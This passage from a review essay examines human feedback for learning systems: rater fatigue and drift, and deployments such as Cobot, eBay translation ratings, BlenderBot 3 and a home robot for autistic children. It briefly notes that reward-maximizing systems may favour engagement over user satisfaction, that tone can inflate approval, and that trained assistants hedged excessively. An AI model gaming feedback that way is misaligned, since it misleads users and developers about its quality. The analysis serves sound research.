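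Competition slightly increased the number of moments at which people gave feedback (p = 0.05), accounting for about 1% of the variation between people (effect size r = 0.10). Among visitors who had also been told to use facial expressions, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant. Agents trained in competition scored somewhat higher, but even with several hundred teachers, those differences could easily have been chance (p = 0.30 and 0.21). The experiment measured the total amount of feedback, so it is unclear whether competition delayed boredom or made people more active from the start.

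Fatigue had long been a practical problem in interactive evolutionary computation, a method for designing things such as images, melodies and hearing-aid settings. A program produces a batch of candidates, a person rates them or picks favourites, and the program combines and alters the best ones to make the next batch. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers and reported that fatigue usually limits a search to 10 or 20 batches. One art program shows 20 images at a time, so 20 batches would mean looking at 400 images. Batch size is also limited, because only so many candidates fit on a screen and a person can remember only so many sounds.

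This limit is a rule of thumb from practice; it was not set by measuring when judgement deteriorates. Takagi also notes that people's ratings fluctuate even when they try to keep to one scale. Simulations based on measured fluctuations suggested that evolutionary search still works well despite them. A steady drift in ratings is harder to tolerate, however, because the search has to follow a moving target instead of settling near one that stays roughly in place.

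### When the standard or the goal changes

A teacher may raise their standards while keeping the same goal, or may change the goal, for example by deciding that a robot should be quiet as well as fast. Both changes can look like inconsistency in the data, because similar behaviour receives different ratings at different times.

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) found such inconsistency in recordings from an earlier study, in which 50 people continuously rated agents playing three computer games. Each person gave five minutes of feedback on bowling and ten minutes each on a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Ji and Chen used an image-recognition model to place similar-looking clips close together on a map, then coloured each clip by its rating. Neighbouring clips often had very different colours, especially in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. In examples from one participant, nearly identical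 clips at least 100 steps apart received very different ratings.

Ji and Chen attribute this to shifting expectations, with people rewarding exploration early on and later expecting the agent to head for the goal. But lapses of attention, slow reactions or noise would also scatter the colours. The clips lasted only three frames, so a participant may have been responding to something that happened just before. A stronger test would check whether ratings of similar behaviour differ more the further apart in time they are, which should happen if expectations shift but not if the variation is random noise.

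The method they developed provides some indirect evidence. It compares ratings only within windows of ten consecutive clips, about five seconds long, on the assumption that a person's standard hardly changes in so short a time. Each window yields 45 pairs. A pair counts as a tie if its ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. Otherwise, the clip with the higher rating counts as preferred. The method then fits a reward model to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula.

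The reasoning resembles the advantage function. Suppose a rating equals the quality of a clip minus the teacher's current expectation. A clip of quality 5 gets +2 when the expectation is 3, but −2 when the expectation has risen to 7. A model trained to predict the ratings themselves therefore has contradictory targets for the same clip. If two clips are rated within a short window, though, the expectation is the same for both and cancels out when their ratings are compared. A clip of quality 6 then gets a higher rating than one of quality 5 at any stage of training.

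When Ji and Chen drew pairs from the whole session instead of from short windows, the agents performed worse. Noise of constant strength would have affected both kinds of pairs equally, so something probably changed slowly during the sessions. It could have been people's standards, their attention or the situations the agent encountered. The participants' goal did not change, since they were all training agents for the same three games.

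Goals can also change because the people in charge revise them. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues followed two groups of paid annotators for about a year. The annotators wrote test conversations for assistants that answer questions from documents, and corrected the assistants' replies. Seven worked for the same company as the researchers and could talk to them directly. The other 40 worked for an outside firm and received instructions through an intermediary.

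After a pilot, the researchers decided that the conversations were too easy for the assistant. They rewrote the instructions, gave new examples and added hints and a checklist to the software. The average number of corrected replies per conversation then rose from 1.5 to 7.0 in the internal group and from 1.1 to 3.0 in the external group. The main change was in what the researchers asked for, but someone who saw only the data might conclude that the annotators had changed their standards or that the assistant had become worse.

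The two groups responded differently to the new instructions, perhaps because only one could ask questions directly. But the internal annotators also had more experience and were paid by the hour, while the outside firm's annotators were paid only for accepted conversations. Group averages also cannot show whether individual annotators grew tired over the year.

### Remedies tested with recruited people

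Changing the form of feedback can make teaching more pleasant. In *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019), 24 people trained two agents to rescue someone from a building with a radiation leak. One agent learned from spoken praise and criticism through policy shaping, the method Cederborg and colleagues had tested in Pac-Man. The other took spoken directions. When told to go right, it kept going right for a set number of steps, and it followed the instruction again whenever it returned to the spot where it had received it.

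Participants found the agent that took directions less frustrating and more intelligent than the other agent, and they better understood how it used what they told it. It also earned more reward after less training time. The number of spoken inputs did not differ significantly between the agents, so the amount of feedback people give is a poor measure of how burdensome they find it. Participants' frustration depended on whether the agent acted on their instructions immediately, whether they could understand its choices and whether they felt powerless. The two agents used different learning methods, so the form of feedback may not explain the whole difference.

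In the same study, a simulated teacher made a method look worse than it was. When the program gave directions at random on 20% of steps, an agent that followed each one for five steps eventually did worse than an agent that followed it for only one. The five-step agent spent much of its time walking into walls, which the simulated teacher did nothing special to correct. A person would have noticed and stepped in. With just two well-chosen directions, the same agent completed the task in ten steps every time. Krening and Feigh point out that they might have discarded the five-step setting if they had relied on the simulation.

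Asking fewer questions is the most direct response to fatigue. In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues let the program keep a large population of candidates but show the user only a few of them, once every several generations. The user picks a favourite, which guides the search until the next question. This reduced the number of evaluations tenfold compared with a standard interactive search that used a small population. However, each answer steers the search for longer, so the program takes longer to respond when the user's aims change. The frustration results also suggest that a tenfold drop in evaluations does not mean a tenfold drop in fatigue.

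Combining feedback from several teachers helps when they share a goal. Ji and Chen trained a separate reward model on each of the 50 participants' ratings, then had all the models vote on which of two clips was better. They used the share of votes as the label for training a new reward model. With only the 15 participants who scored highest on cognitive tests, their method without voting beat the earlier method, which predicts ratings directly, in all three games. With all 50, it fell slightly behind in the treasure hunt. Voting gave the best results with either group. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, agents trained with voting also did better than agents trained on a reward written by experts.

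Some improvement is expected, because each voted label draws on data from 50 people instead of one. The extra data does not explain all of it, since a single reward model trained on everyone's data did worse than voting in the two harder games (though it did better at bowling). Voting suits tasks like finding treasure, where disagreement mostly reflects error. If the 50 people wanted different styles of driving, the majority's answer would be wrong for many of them.

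The remaining option is to teach people how the learner interprets their feedback. Simple instructions have had mixed results. Sophie's teachers knew their messages were supposed to be feedback, but many used them as guidance anyway. In the Pac-Man experiment, a few sentences about silence changed how people taught but made their feedback less useful. Ho and colleagues told the dog trainers only that the dog would learn from their feedback, so it is unclear whether a warning about loops would have helped. Teaching people to suit the algorithm can also remove information from their feedback. A teacher who learns to rate every action against a fixed standard no longer signals that mediocre behaviour is an improvement.

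The alternative is to adapt the algorithm to people. The dogs that treated feedback as comments succeeded with teachers who had no special training, in a task where the reward-maximizing dogs failed. This is probably the strongest evidence for a remedy here, because hundreds of people took part and their teaching determined what the dogs learned.

### The limits of a single session

Most of these experiments lasted only minutes. Ji and Chen analysed ratings from 25 minutes of feedback per person, and the Mountain Car students taught for a single attempt. Such short sessions can reveal impatience with a repetitive task, but not the gradual loss of interest that might set in over weeks as the novelty fades. However, MacGlashan and colleagues cite reports of problems with declining feedback in an early system that learned in an online chat room.

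Payment makes it even harder to tell how much effort people would make without it. Sophie's teachers earned more if the robot baked well, and the dog trainers expected a bonus for good results. The museum visitors had no such incentive, but they were on a family outing, and some were competing with their relatives. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence of whether someone would correct a household robot on an ordinary evening.

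Stopping also has different consequences in a laboratory. A participant who stops teaching never has to use the half-trained agent, whereas an owner who stops must either put up with its faults or give up using it. Researchers can record when a participant stops, but they cannot tell from this which an owner would choose.

Assigning the goals was another limitation, because participants could raise their standards for a dog that walks to a house but had little reason to decide that it should go somewhere else. To observe a real change of aim, researchers would need people to choose their own goals and return several times. Showing them some of the same behaviour at each visit and asking what they now want would help distinguish a new goal from a careless answer. Researchers could also measure how many people come back.

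## Learning systems left running among the public

A few research teams have deployed learning systems, or systems that collect training data for them, outside the laboratory, where people were free to ignore them. Well-documented cases include an agent in an online community, a translation system on a shopping site, a public chatbot and a robot in family homes.

### An agent in an online community

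LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world, opened in 1990. Its users move between rooms, talk, and act out gestures by typing commands such as "hug". *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes a software agent that spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held between five and 20 users. Cobot could already chat and answer questions about who talked to whom. In May 2000, the researchers also made it act unprompted and learn from users' reactions which actions they liked.

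Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two users, comment on the mood of the room, raise a topic in one of four ways, or start one of two kinds of "roll call", a local word game that people join if they agree with a phrase. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and Cobot treated gestures such as hugs and spanks as weaker versions of the same signals. It credited any feedback to its latest unprompted action, even if the user was responding to something else Cobot had said.

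Isbell and colleagues gave each user a separate value function, which estimates how much reward each action will bring from that user, given circumstances such as how busy the room is and whether the user's friends are there. Cobot then chose its next action from a mixture of the policies it had learned for everyone present. A single value function would have had to learn from scratch how the presence of each of about 250 people mattered, from fewer than 700 pieces of feedback a month. It would also have let the most active trainers impose their tastes on everybody else.

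Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions, and about 5% of them drew a reward or punishment. The feedback came from 254 users, 218 of whom gave feedback 20 times or fewer. One user, User M, did so 594 times, or 19% of the total. Another user followed Cobot to its home room, where it was usually alone, and trained it there.

For most users, Cobot learned almost nothing, and its policy stayed close to choosing among the nine actions at random. For User M, it learned to choose roll calls 99% of the time. When User M entered the Living Room, Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls, and it shifted back when User M left. The separate value functions therefore worked as the researchers intended, but nothing Cobot learned from one user carried over to another, so a person who gave feedback five times had hardly any influence.

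### Why reward fell while the agent learned

The standard sign of success in reinforcement learning is a rise in average reward per action. Cobot's average fell, even for User M and another dedicated trainer, User S, whose preferences it had clearly learned. Isbell and colleagues say this happened because satisfied users stop responding and tastes change as novelty wears off.

The first reason is that average feedback per action can fall as the agent improves, because users respond less often. Suppose a user responds to 20 of an agent's first 100 actions, with 12 rewards of +1 and eight punishments of −1. The average is (12 − 8) / 100, or 0.04 per action. Later, when the agent mostly does what the user likes, the user rewards two actions in 100 and punishes none, so the average falls to 0.02. MacGlashan and colleagues' advantage model predicts the same decline, because behaviour that has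 become normal no longer earns praise.

The evidence for this explanation is thin, since it rests on Users M and S. Both gave less feedback as the months passed, but they may have grown tired of training Cobot, or of the actions they had taught it. The researchers support the second reason mainly with their own experience of LambdaMOO, where popular new objects often became irritants, and they concede that the effect is hard to quantify. Cobot did learn that one user disliked roll calls when there had been several already, but this shows annoyance at repetition within a short period rather than a change of taste over months.

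A falling average reward can therefore mean that users are satisfied, bored or gone, and these call for opposite responses from a developer. A rising average can also mislead, because if satisfied users stop giving feedback, an algorithm that maximizes total reward will favour actions that keep people responding over actions that satisfy them.

Isbell and colleagues checked whether Cobot's policy for User M matched the actions that User M had rewarded, and found almost perfect agreement. This shows that the learning algorithm worked, but it can't show whether User M still enjoyed roll calls in the fifth month.

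Cobot's popularity would not have settled the question either, because it rose before Cobot learned from rewards. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), a fuller account of the project, reports that users' interactions with Cobot increased from three to more than 50 per 1,000 events in the room when it began answering questions about social statistics. The researchers tested the learning version in a private room with a few friendly users first, partly to find out how often it could speak without annoying people. In the public room, some users still complained about the amount of text that Cobot added. The researchers gave users a command to silence it for a while and let some regulars tell it to ignore particular people.

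### Star ratings and searches on eBay

Cobot was not also tested in simulation, so nobody can say how much worse it did than a simulation would have predicted. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) make that comparison in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* for a system that translates eBay product titles from English into Spanish. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches human translations. Their starting system, which had not been trained on product titles, scored 28.4.

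In the simulation, a program rated the system's translations of about 62,000 titles by comparing each with a human translation. The researchers then trained the system on the log of translations and ratings in two ways. One method made highly rated translations more likely relative to others. The second also used a reward model to estimate ratings for translations not in the log. As a control, they repeated the first method after shuffling the ratings among the translations. They then did the same with real customers' ratings.

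| Source of ratings | First method | First method, shuffled ratings | With reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 30.2 | 28.2 | 31.1 |
| eBay customers | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.4 |

Simulated ratings improved the translations by about two or three points. Customers' ratings brought no improvement, and shuffling them made no difference.

The customers had rated 69,412 titles from one to five stars, without instructions on what the stars meant, and more than half of the titles had a perfect average. When three bilingual experts re-rated 1,000 of the translations, their scores did not correlate with the customers' (ρ = −0.05). The experts barely agreed with one another either (κ = 0.12, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Many titles are strings of keywords, which are hard to judge as translations. Customers may also have been rating the photograph, the product or their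 shopping experience. A title for bean seeds averaged one star from customers and 4.7 from the experts.

Three other experts looked at 2,000 customer ratings and agreed with 42% of them, mostly the high ones. The sample was balanced, so it probably contained a larger share of low ratings than customers gave overall. Agreement with the full set may therefore be higher.

The comparison with simulation isn't entirely fair to the customers. The program that simulated ratings used a version of BLEU, the same measure used to test the trained system. Oracles that know a game's score have a similar advantage. The customers had also rated translations from eBay's existing system, while the program rated translations from the system the researchers were training. Neither difference explains why shuffling the customers' ratings had no effect.

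Imitating the logged translations worked much better. It raised BLEU to 34.5 with all of the rated titles, 34.4 with only the five-star titles, and 34.2 with a random selection of the same size. The system was learning how product titles look in Spanish, and the ratings added no detectable benefit. Without the random selection, a developer could easily have credited the five-star ratings with a gain of six points.

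A signal from customers' searches was more useful. When a customer searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles back into Spanish. If the customer clicked on a title, eBay stored it with the query. One customer searched for a "candado" (a lock) for a bicycle, but the translated title used "cerradura", another word for lock. Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the system for using words from the customer's query. They removed 85% of the original collection, mainly to avoid errors from the query translation and the search, which left 164,065 pairs of queries and clicked titles.

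Adding the reward to imitation raised the share of query words that appeared in the translated titles from 63.2% to 68.1%, but raised BLEU only from 34.4 to 34.5. The reward taught the system to use shoppers' vocabulary, and nearly all of the improvement in BLEU came from imitation. The researchers did not test whether this helped shoppers find products more easily.

Five-point ratings can still be useful. In Heidelberg University's 2019 article *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Stefan Riezler, who also worked on the eBay study, describes a more controlled experiment in which ratings of just 800 translations improved a system by more than one BLEU point. The researchers adjusted for each rater's personal scale and removed raters who contradicted themselves. Riezler also notes that a commercial service shows customers only the translation it considers best. Its logs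 therefore contain little evidence about alternatives, however many customers respond.

### The public and crowdworkers as judges of a chatbot

Meta opened the chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022, partly to collect conversations and feedback for research. Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the site asked for a reason after a thumbs-down.

Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, describe earlier tests in which crowdworkers judged chatbots during assigned tasks. Good/bad judgements raised the older BlenderBot 2's share of good replies from 33% to at most 38%. Adding corrections to particular steps, such as a badly chosen web search, raised it to 47%. The most useful feedback took the most work to give, and the public gave little of even the simplest kind. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by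 Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from BlenderBot 3's first three and a half months in public use. Users reacted to about 4% of the bot's messages, and 69% of users never reacted.

The researchers asked crowdworkers to judge some of the same messages, with three workers voting on each. The workers approved of 90% of the messages that users had liked and 83% of those that had drawn no reaction. But they also approved of about half of the messages that users had disliked, when the results are weighted by how often users gave each reason. Shuster and colleagues had earlier found that crowdworkers agreed with 79% of dislikes, but these researchers counted a message as disliked if even one of the three workers disliked it. Public feedback can thus look reliable or unreliable depending on how researchers combine the votes. A worker who reads someone else's conversation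 may also miss what that person wanted from it.

Xu and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of feedback and on the two combined, and tested them against labels on which three crowdworkers had agreed unanimously. The model trained on 94,428 reactions from the public matched those labels 80.7% of the time. The model trained on only 22,928 crowdworker judgements matched them 88.8% of the time, and the combined model 89.2%. Crowdworker feedback was therefore better at predicting the judgements of other crowdworkers, but the test leaves open whose feedback better predicts what users like.

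The researchers used a reward model to label every logged message as good or bad, then trained the chatbot to make good messages more likely and bad ones less likely. In trials with a smaller version of the bot, training directly on the public's reactions raised the share of good replies from 83.3% to 85.1%. Using a reward model trained on those same reactions to fill in the missing labels raised it to 89.5%. A reward model also scored the replies in these trials, so the figures may overstate how well the bots trained with similar models performed.

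Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the final version's replies as good, compared with 85.3% of the original's. Live users liked 3.47% of the final version's messages, up from 2.12%, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%. The live test covered 957 conversations. If these were split evenly between the two versions and were of the usual length, the difference in dislikes is about a dozen clicks.

Here visitors reacted more often to a better system, whereas Cobot's trainers reacted less often as Cobot improved. The most likely reason is the length of use. A pleasantly surprised visitor may click a thumbs-up once, but User M had months to tire of giving feedback.

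### Hostile users

Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as adversarial if an automatic safety check flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold they call relatively arbitrary. By this standard, 26% of conversations were adversarial. Crowdworkers considered 46% of the users' messages in these conversations good, compared with 75% in the others.

The proportion depended on who had heard of the bot. Before the launch, the researchers attracted some users with a small advertising campaign. These users were much less hostile and said far less about politics or Meta than those who arrived after the press coverage. Like Cobot's friendly testers, they were a poor guide to how the later public would behave, even though they were real people using the actual system.

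Hostile users could spoil a system that learns from them, by approving of abuse, for example. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to filter out such "trolls". Their filters train a model on part of the data and use it to check the labels in the rest. A filter by message drops each label that the model disputes, and a filter by user drops everything from a person whose labels it disputes too often. A third approach scores each label as

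score = α × f + (1 − α) × F

where f is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, F is the average of f over the same user's other messages, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5 and f is 0.6. The score is 0.75 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but only 0.4 if they average 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep the first label and drop the second.

The researchers tested these filters mainly on simulated trolls. The table gives the error rate of a program that learned to recognise unsafe messages when half of its teachers were trolls. One kind of troll reversed 80% of labels, and the other wrote only hard-to-spot abuse and labelled it safe.

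| Filter | No trolls | Trolls who reverse labels | Trolls who call abuse safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| By message | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| By user | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| By user, then by message | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of bad labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Filtering by both user and message worked best against trolls who reversed labels. All four filters did more harm than good against the other kind of troll. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such abuse.

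Filtering achieved much less with real feedback. When Xu and colleagues removed reactions from users who often disagreed with the model, the accuracy of the reward model trained on public feedback rose only from 80.7% to 82.0%. The filter may have missed many trolls, or trolling may not have been the main problem. Even in adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 81% of the messages that users had liked, which suggests that people who insult a chatbot can still rate it honestly.

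Filters of this kind also can't distinguish a troll from a sincere person with unusual tastes, since both disagree with the model. Cobot avoided that problem by keeping a separate value function for each person, so that people influenced the agent only when they were present, but this required far more feedback from each person than most gave.

### A robot in family homes

A system can avoid asking users for their opinions. Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism*, placed a tabletop robot in the homes of 17 autistic children aged three to seven, for an average of 41 days each. The children played maths games with it on a tablet, and families could switch it on and off whenever they liked. The researchers encouraged five sessions a week and collected the robot once the child had completed at least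 20.

The robot learned which of five difficulty levels to use for each of ten games. Its reward was the number of the difficulty level if the child made no more than five mistakes, and minus that number otherwise. This pushed the robot towards the hardest level the child could manage. A similar rule, based on mistakes and requests for help, set how much assistance the robot gave.

Every game produced a reward without a child or parent having to rate anything, but data were still scarce. Twenty sessions with one round of each game give 200 rounds, or four for each combination of game and level. The children were also supposed to improve, so a level that was too hard in the first week might suit them in the fourth.

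Clabaugh and colleagues report that the robot adapted to each child's proficiency, that all the children improved at the targeted skills, and that most families found it useful. But the reward reflected the researchers' goal of suitably difficult practice rather than what the child wanted, so a bored child who answered correctly would have looked like a success. The researchers measured engagement separately, using video, but technical problems left only seven participants with enough video and audio to analyse.

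### Response rate, concentration and drift

| | Cobot | eBay star ratings | BlenderBot 3 | Home robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | About 5% of actions | Unknown; 148,000 ratings | About 4% of messages | Every game |
| Concentration | One of 254 users gave 19% of feedback | Not reported | 31% of users gave all of it | Each child trained a separate policy |
| Drift | Less feedback over time; possible boredom | Not examined | Audience changed after press coverage | Children's skills expected to change |

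Cobot and BlenderBot 3 had similar response rates despite the 22 years between them. Two cases can't establish a general rate, but both rates are far below that of a simulated teacher, which answers every query. A low rate matters less if the people who respond resemble those who don't, since 4% of 2.8 million messages is still more than 100,000 reactions. The eBay results show that having many ratings doesn't help if they measure the wrong thing.

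Concentration affects the systems differently. In a pooled reward model, someone like User M would count as much as hundreds of occasional users. With a separate model for each person, the occasional users hardly count. Systems that group similar users could fall between these extremes, but none of the four grouped users.

"Drift" covers several different changes here. One person may grow bored, a child may learn, or a new crowd may arrive with other intentions. These changes need different remedies. Giving more weight to recent feedback could help when a child is learning, but after a burst of publicity it would tune the system to the newcomers.

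### What these deployments can't establish about cause

None of the live deployments had a control group that could isolate the effect of the system's learning. The children in the robot study were also receiving full-time education and therapy, and they might have improved as much with a robot that chose levels at random. Clabaugh and colleagues compared each child before and after, which is common in autism research because the children differ so much, but that comparison cannot rule out these explanations. Xu and colleagues do not describe randomly assigning live BlenderBot users to the two versions, so differences between the visitors may account for part of the difference in likes.

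Feedback can also become more favourable simply because critics have left and are missing from later data. Repeating the Cobot study would not resolve this, because Isbell and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to replicate an experiment in a community like LambdaMOO.

The best causal evidence comes from eBay, where researchers shuffled the ratings and retrained on the same log. They found that the ratings had no useful effect on BLEU, but researchers can't tell from a log how customers would have reacted to the new translations. To find out, they would have to randomly assign users to a system that learns or to a frozen copy of it, then compare something other than the rewards, such as whether people found what they were looking for.

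## Paid raters compared with the users of deployed assistants

Cobot's users, eBay's customers and BlenderBot 3's visitors judged systems they were using for their own purposes. But much of the human feedback for the most popular chat assistants comes from paid raters, whose situation differs from a user's in almost every way that could affect their judgement.

| | Paid rater | Deployed user |
|---|---|---|
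| Whose question is it? | Usually a stranger's, or one invented for the job | The user's own |
| Instructions | Usually written guidelines | None |
| Reason to judge carefully | Pay and further work | Little, since one click rarely changes the next answer |
| Knowledge | Knows the guidelines, but not the user's circumstances | Knows what the question was for, but may be unable to check the answer |
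| Time | Paid working time | A moment between other tasks |
| How often | Every item in the job | Whenever the user feels like it |

### Two designs from 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that was better at doing what people asked. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The researchers screened candidates by checking how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and by grading the answers they wrote to delicate requests. They looked for roughly 75% agreement and a writing score of 6 out of 7.

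Customers wrote 80% of the roughly 33,000 prompts in the reward model's training data using the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models, and contractors wrote the rest. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so this was a quick way to collect them. The contractors worked from detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

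Those instructions told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same person could follow them correctly and still choose differently in the two tasks. They also told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. Asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. The researchers acknowledge that, by writing the instructions, they trained the model on their own preferences as well as the contractors'.

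Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, gave its raters more freedom. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), workers from Upwork and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, chatted with a model about anything they liked. At each turn they picked the more helpful and honest of two replies, largely by their own idea of helpfulness and honesty. In a separate task they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the worse one. Anthropic selected workers for the quality of their writing, expecting that people who wrote interesting messages would also judge replies well. At first, about 20 people produced some 80% of the data.

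These workers judged replies to their own messages, as users do, but they wrote the messages to earn money and seldom needed the answer. The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. A user who needed the linked page would have discovered this with one click.

### How often raters agree

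Two people comparing the same pair of answers will agree half the time even if both choose at random. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a study in which raters compared summaries, found 72% agreement. Agreement ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the difficulty of the pair and the skill of the rater. *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and safety separately, and compared the results with a single overall judgement. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, measured how often one rater agreed with the others on 11 kinds of task.

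| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with one another | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened raters with one another | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened raters with one another | 77% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* | Raters with researchers | 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Raters with one another, overall judgement | 62% |
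| *Safe RLHF* | Raters with one another, helpfulness only | 69% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Raters with one another, safety only | 67% |
| *HREF* | One rater with the others | 60–74%, depending on the task |

The studies used different questions and different models, so small differences between rows mean little. A simple calculation helps to interpret the figures. Suppose every pair has a correct answer, and each rater independently finds it with probability p. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

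agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If each question has a correct answer and raters err independently, agreement of 73% implies that each rater is right 84% of the time, and agreement of 63% implies 75%. Under the same assumptions, if individual raters agree with a researcher 72% of the time, the majority vote of three raters should agree with the researcher 78% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* measured 77%, so in that task much of the disagreement behaved like independent error. The calculation can't reveal biases that raters share, and it doesn't apply to questions of taste, which have no correct answer.

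Raters also don't have to be specially selected to agree with one another. OpenAI's unscreened raters agreed with one another at least as often as the screened ones, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of their raters. The models predicted the remaining raters' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters whose choices they were trained on. One group of raters could therefore stand in for another, but this is weak evidence that raters could stand in for users, because both groups came from the same two suppliers.

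The *Safe RLHF* figures suggest that narrower questions make raters more consistent. Those raters agreed least on overall judgements, which are what users give when they click a thumbs-up, and users give them without instructions.

### Rater practice since then

Recent projects still select raters carefully. For *HREF*, 50 people with university degrees and near-perfect records on the recruitment site Prolific took a qualification test. They had to choose correctly on at least nine of ten easy pairs, and the researchers hired 16 of them at $16 an hour. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, report that the major language-model companies employ full-time annotators and can monitor their work. Guidelines can also change during a project, as they did in Rosenthal and colleagues' year-long study.

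Human ratings are now only part of the training data. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, says that current training often includes synthetic data that developers generate from written principles, though human feedback still plays a central role.

### The person in the conversation and the outsider

OpenAI's contractors had to infer from the prompt alone what a customer wanted, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear. Ouyang and colleagues concede that a contractor's reading could differ from what the customer meant. Such differences can be large. In the BlenderBot 3 data, crowdworkers approved of about half of the messages that users had disliked.

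*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) compared the views of users and outside annotators across several tasks. Crowdworkers used language models to hold conversations, answer quiz questions, solve crosswords, summarise texts and write metaphors. In the summarising task, these users judged the models' performance differently from outside annotators.

The crossword task shows that the person in the conversation is not always the better judge. Players found TextDavinci, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, significantly more helpful than the other models, but it significantly improved the accuracy of their letters in only one of five puzzles. In another, players did worse with help from either model trained to follow instructions. A likely reason is that these models gave wrong answers fluently and confidently, though an outsider with the solution would have noticed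 the errors.

In conversation, however, a list of criteria could miss what users cared about. People rated TextDavinci above an older model, Davinci, for fluency, good sense and almost everything else. But they were about as inclined to keep talking to Davinci, perhaps because its replies were the most specific to what they had said. Adding up the ratings for each quality would therefore have overstated how much users preferred talking to TextDavinci.

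These crowdworkers did tasks that researchers had set. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) came closer to ordinary use by letting 1,500 paid participants from around the world talk to 21 language models about topics of their choice. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes an answer good. The researchers did steer the topics somewhat by asking participants to have two of their six conversations about their values and two about something controversial.

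Before the conversations, participants said how much various qualities mattered to them. Their answers correlated only weakly with the qualities they later praised in their preferred model or gave as reasons for choosing it. Kirk and colleagues warn that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain the weak correlation. If people's stated preferences do differ from their choices, guidelines based on what people say they want will leave out some of the qualities they choose models for.

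The survey also suggests that one set of guidelines can represent most people's views on factual accuracy, but not on whether an assistant should reflect their values. Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, giving these qualities average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Whether a model should reflect their own values scored an average of 54, with answers spread widely on both sides.

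### Who clicks the thumbs

Paid raters judge everything in their batch, but users choose what to rate. BlenderBot 3's users reacted to about 4% of its messages, though that rate comes from a weak chatbot in 2022 and may not hold for current assistants. Counting only thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions also misses implicit feedback, such as a rephrased question.

Approval ratings can mislead when dissatisfied users are more likely to respond than satisfied ones. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are good, and users honestly rate 1% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. The company receives nine thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down, so approval appears to be 47% although 90% of the answers were good. With a million answers, the estimate would be more precise but would still be about 47%.

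The distortion follows a simple rule:

thumbs-up / thumbs-down = (good answers / bad answers) × (response rate for good / response rate for bad)

Here the true ratio is 9, and the response rates multiply it by 0.1 to give 0.9. If the response rates stay the same, the company can still use thumbs to tell which of two versions is better. With 950 good answers, apparent approval rises to 66%, which makes the improvement look much larger than it is but still shows the right direction.

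The comparison fails if a new version changes people's willingness to give feedback. Suppose a warmer tone makes satisfied users twice as likely to click thumbs-up, while the quality of the answers stays the same. Thumbs-up rise from nine to 18 and thumbs-down stay at ten, so approval rises from 47% to 64%, and training on this data would reward the tone.

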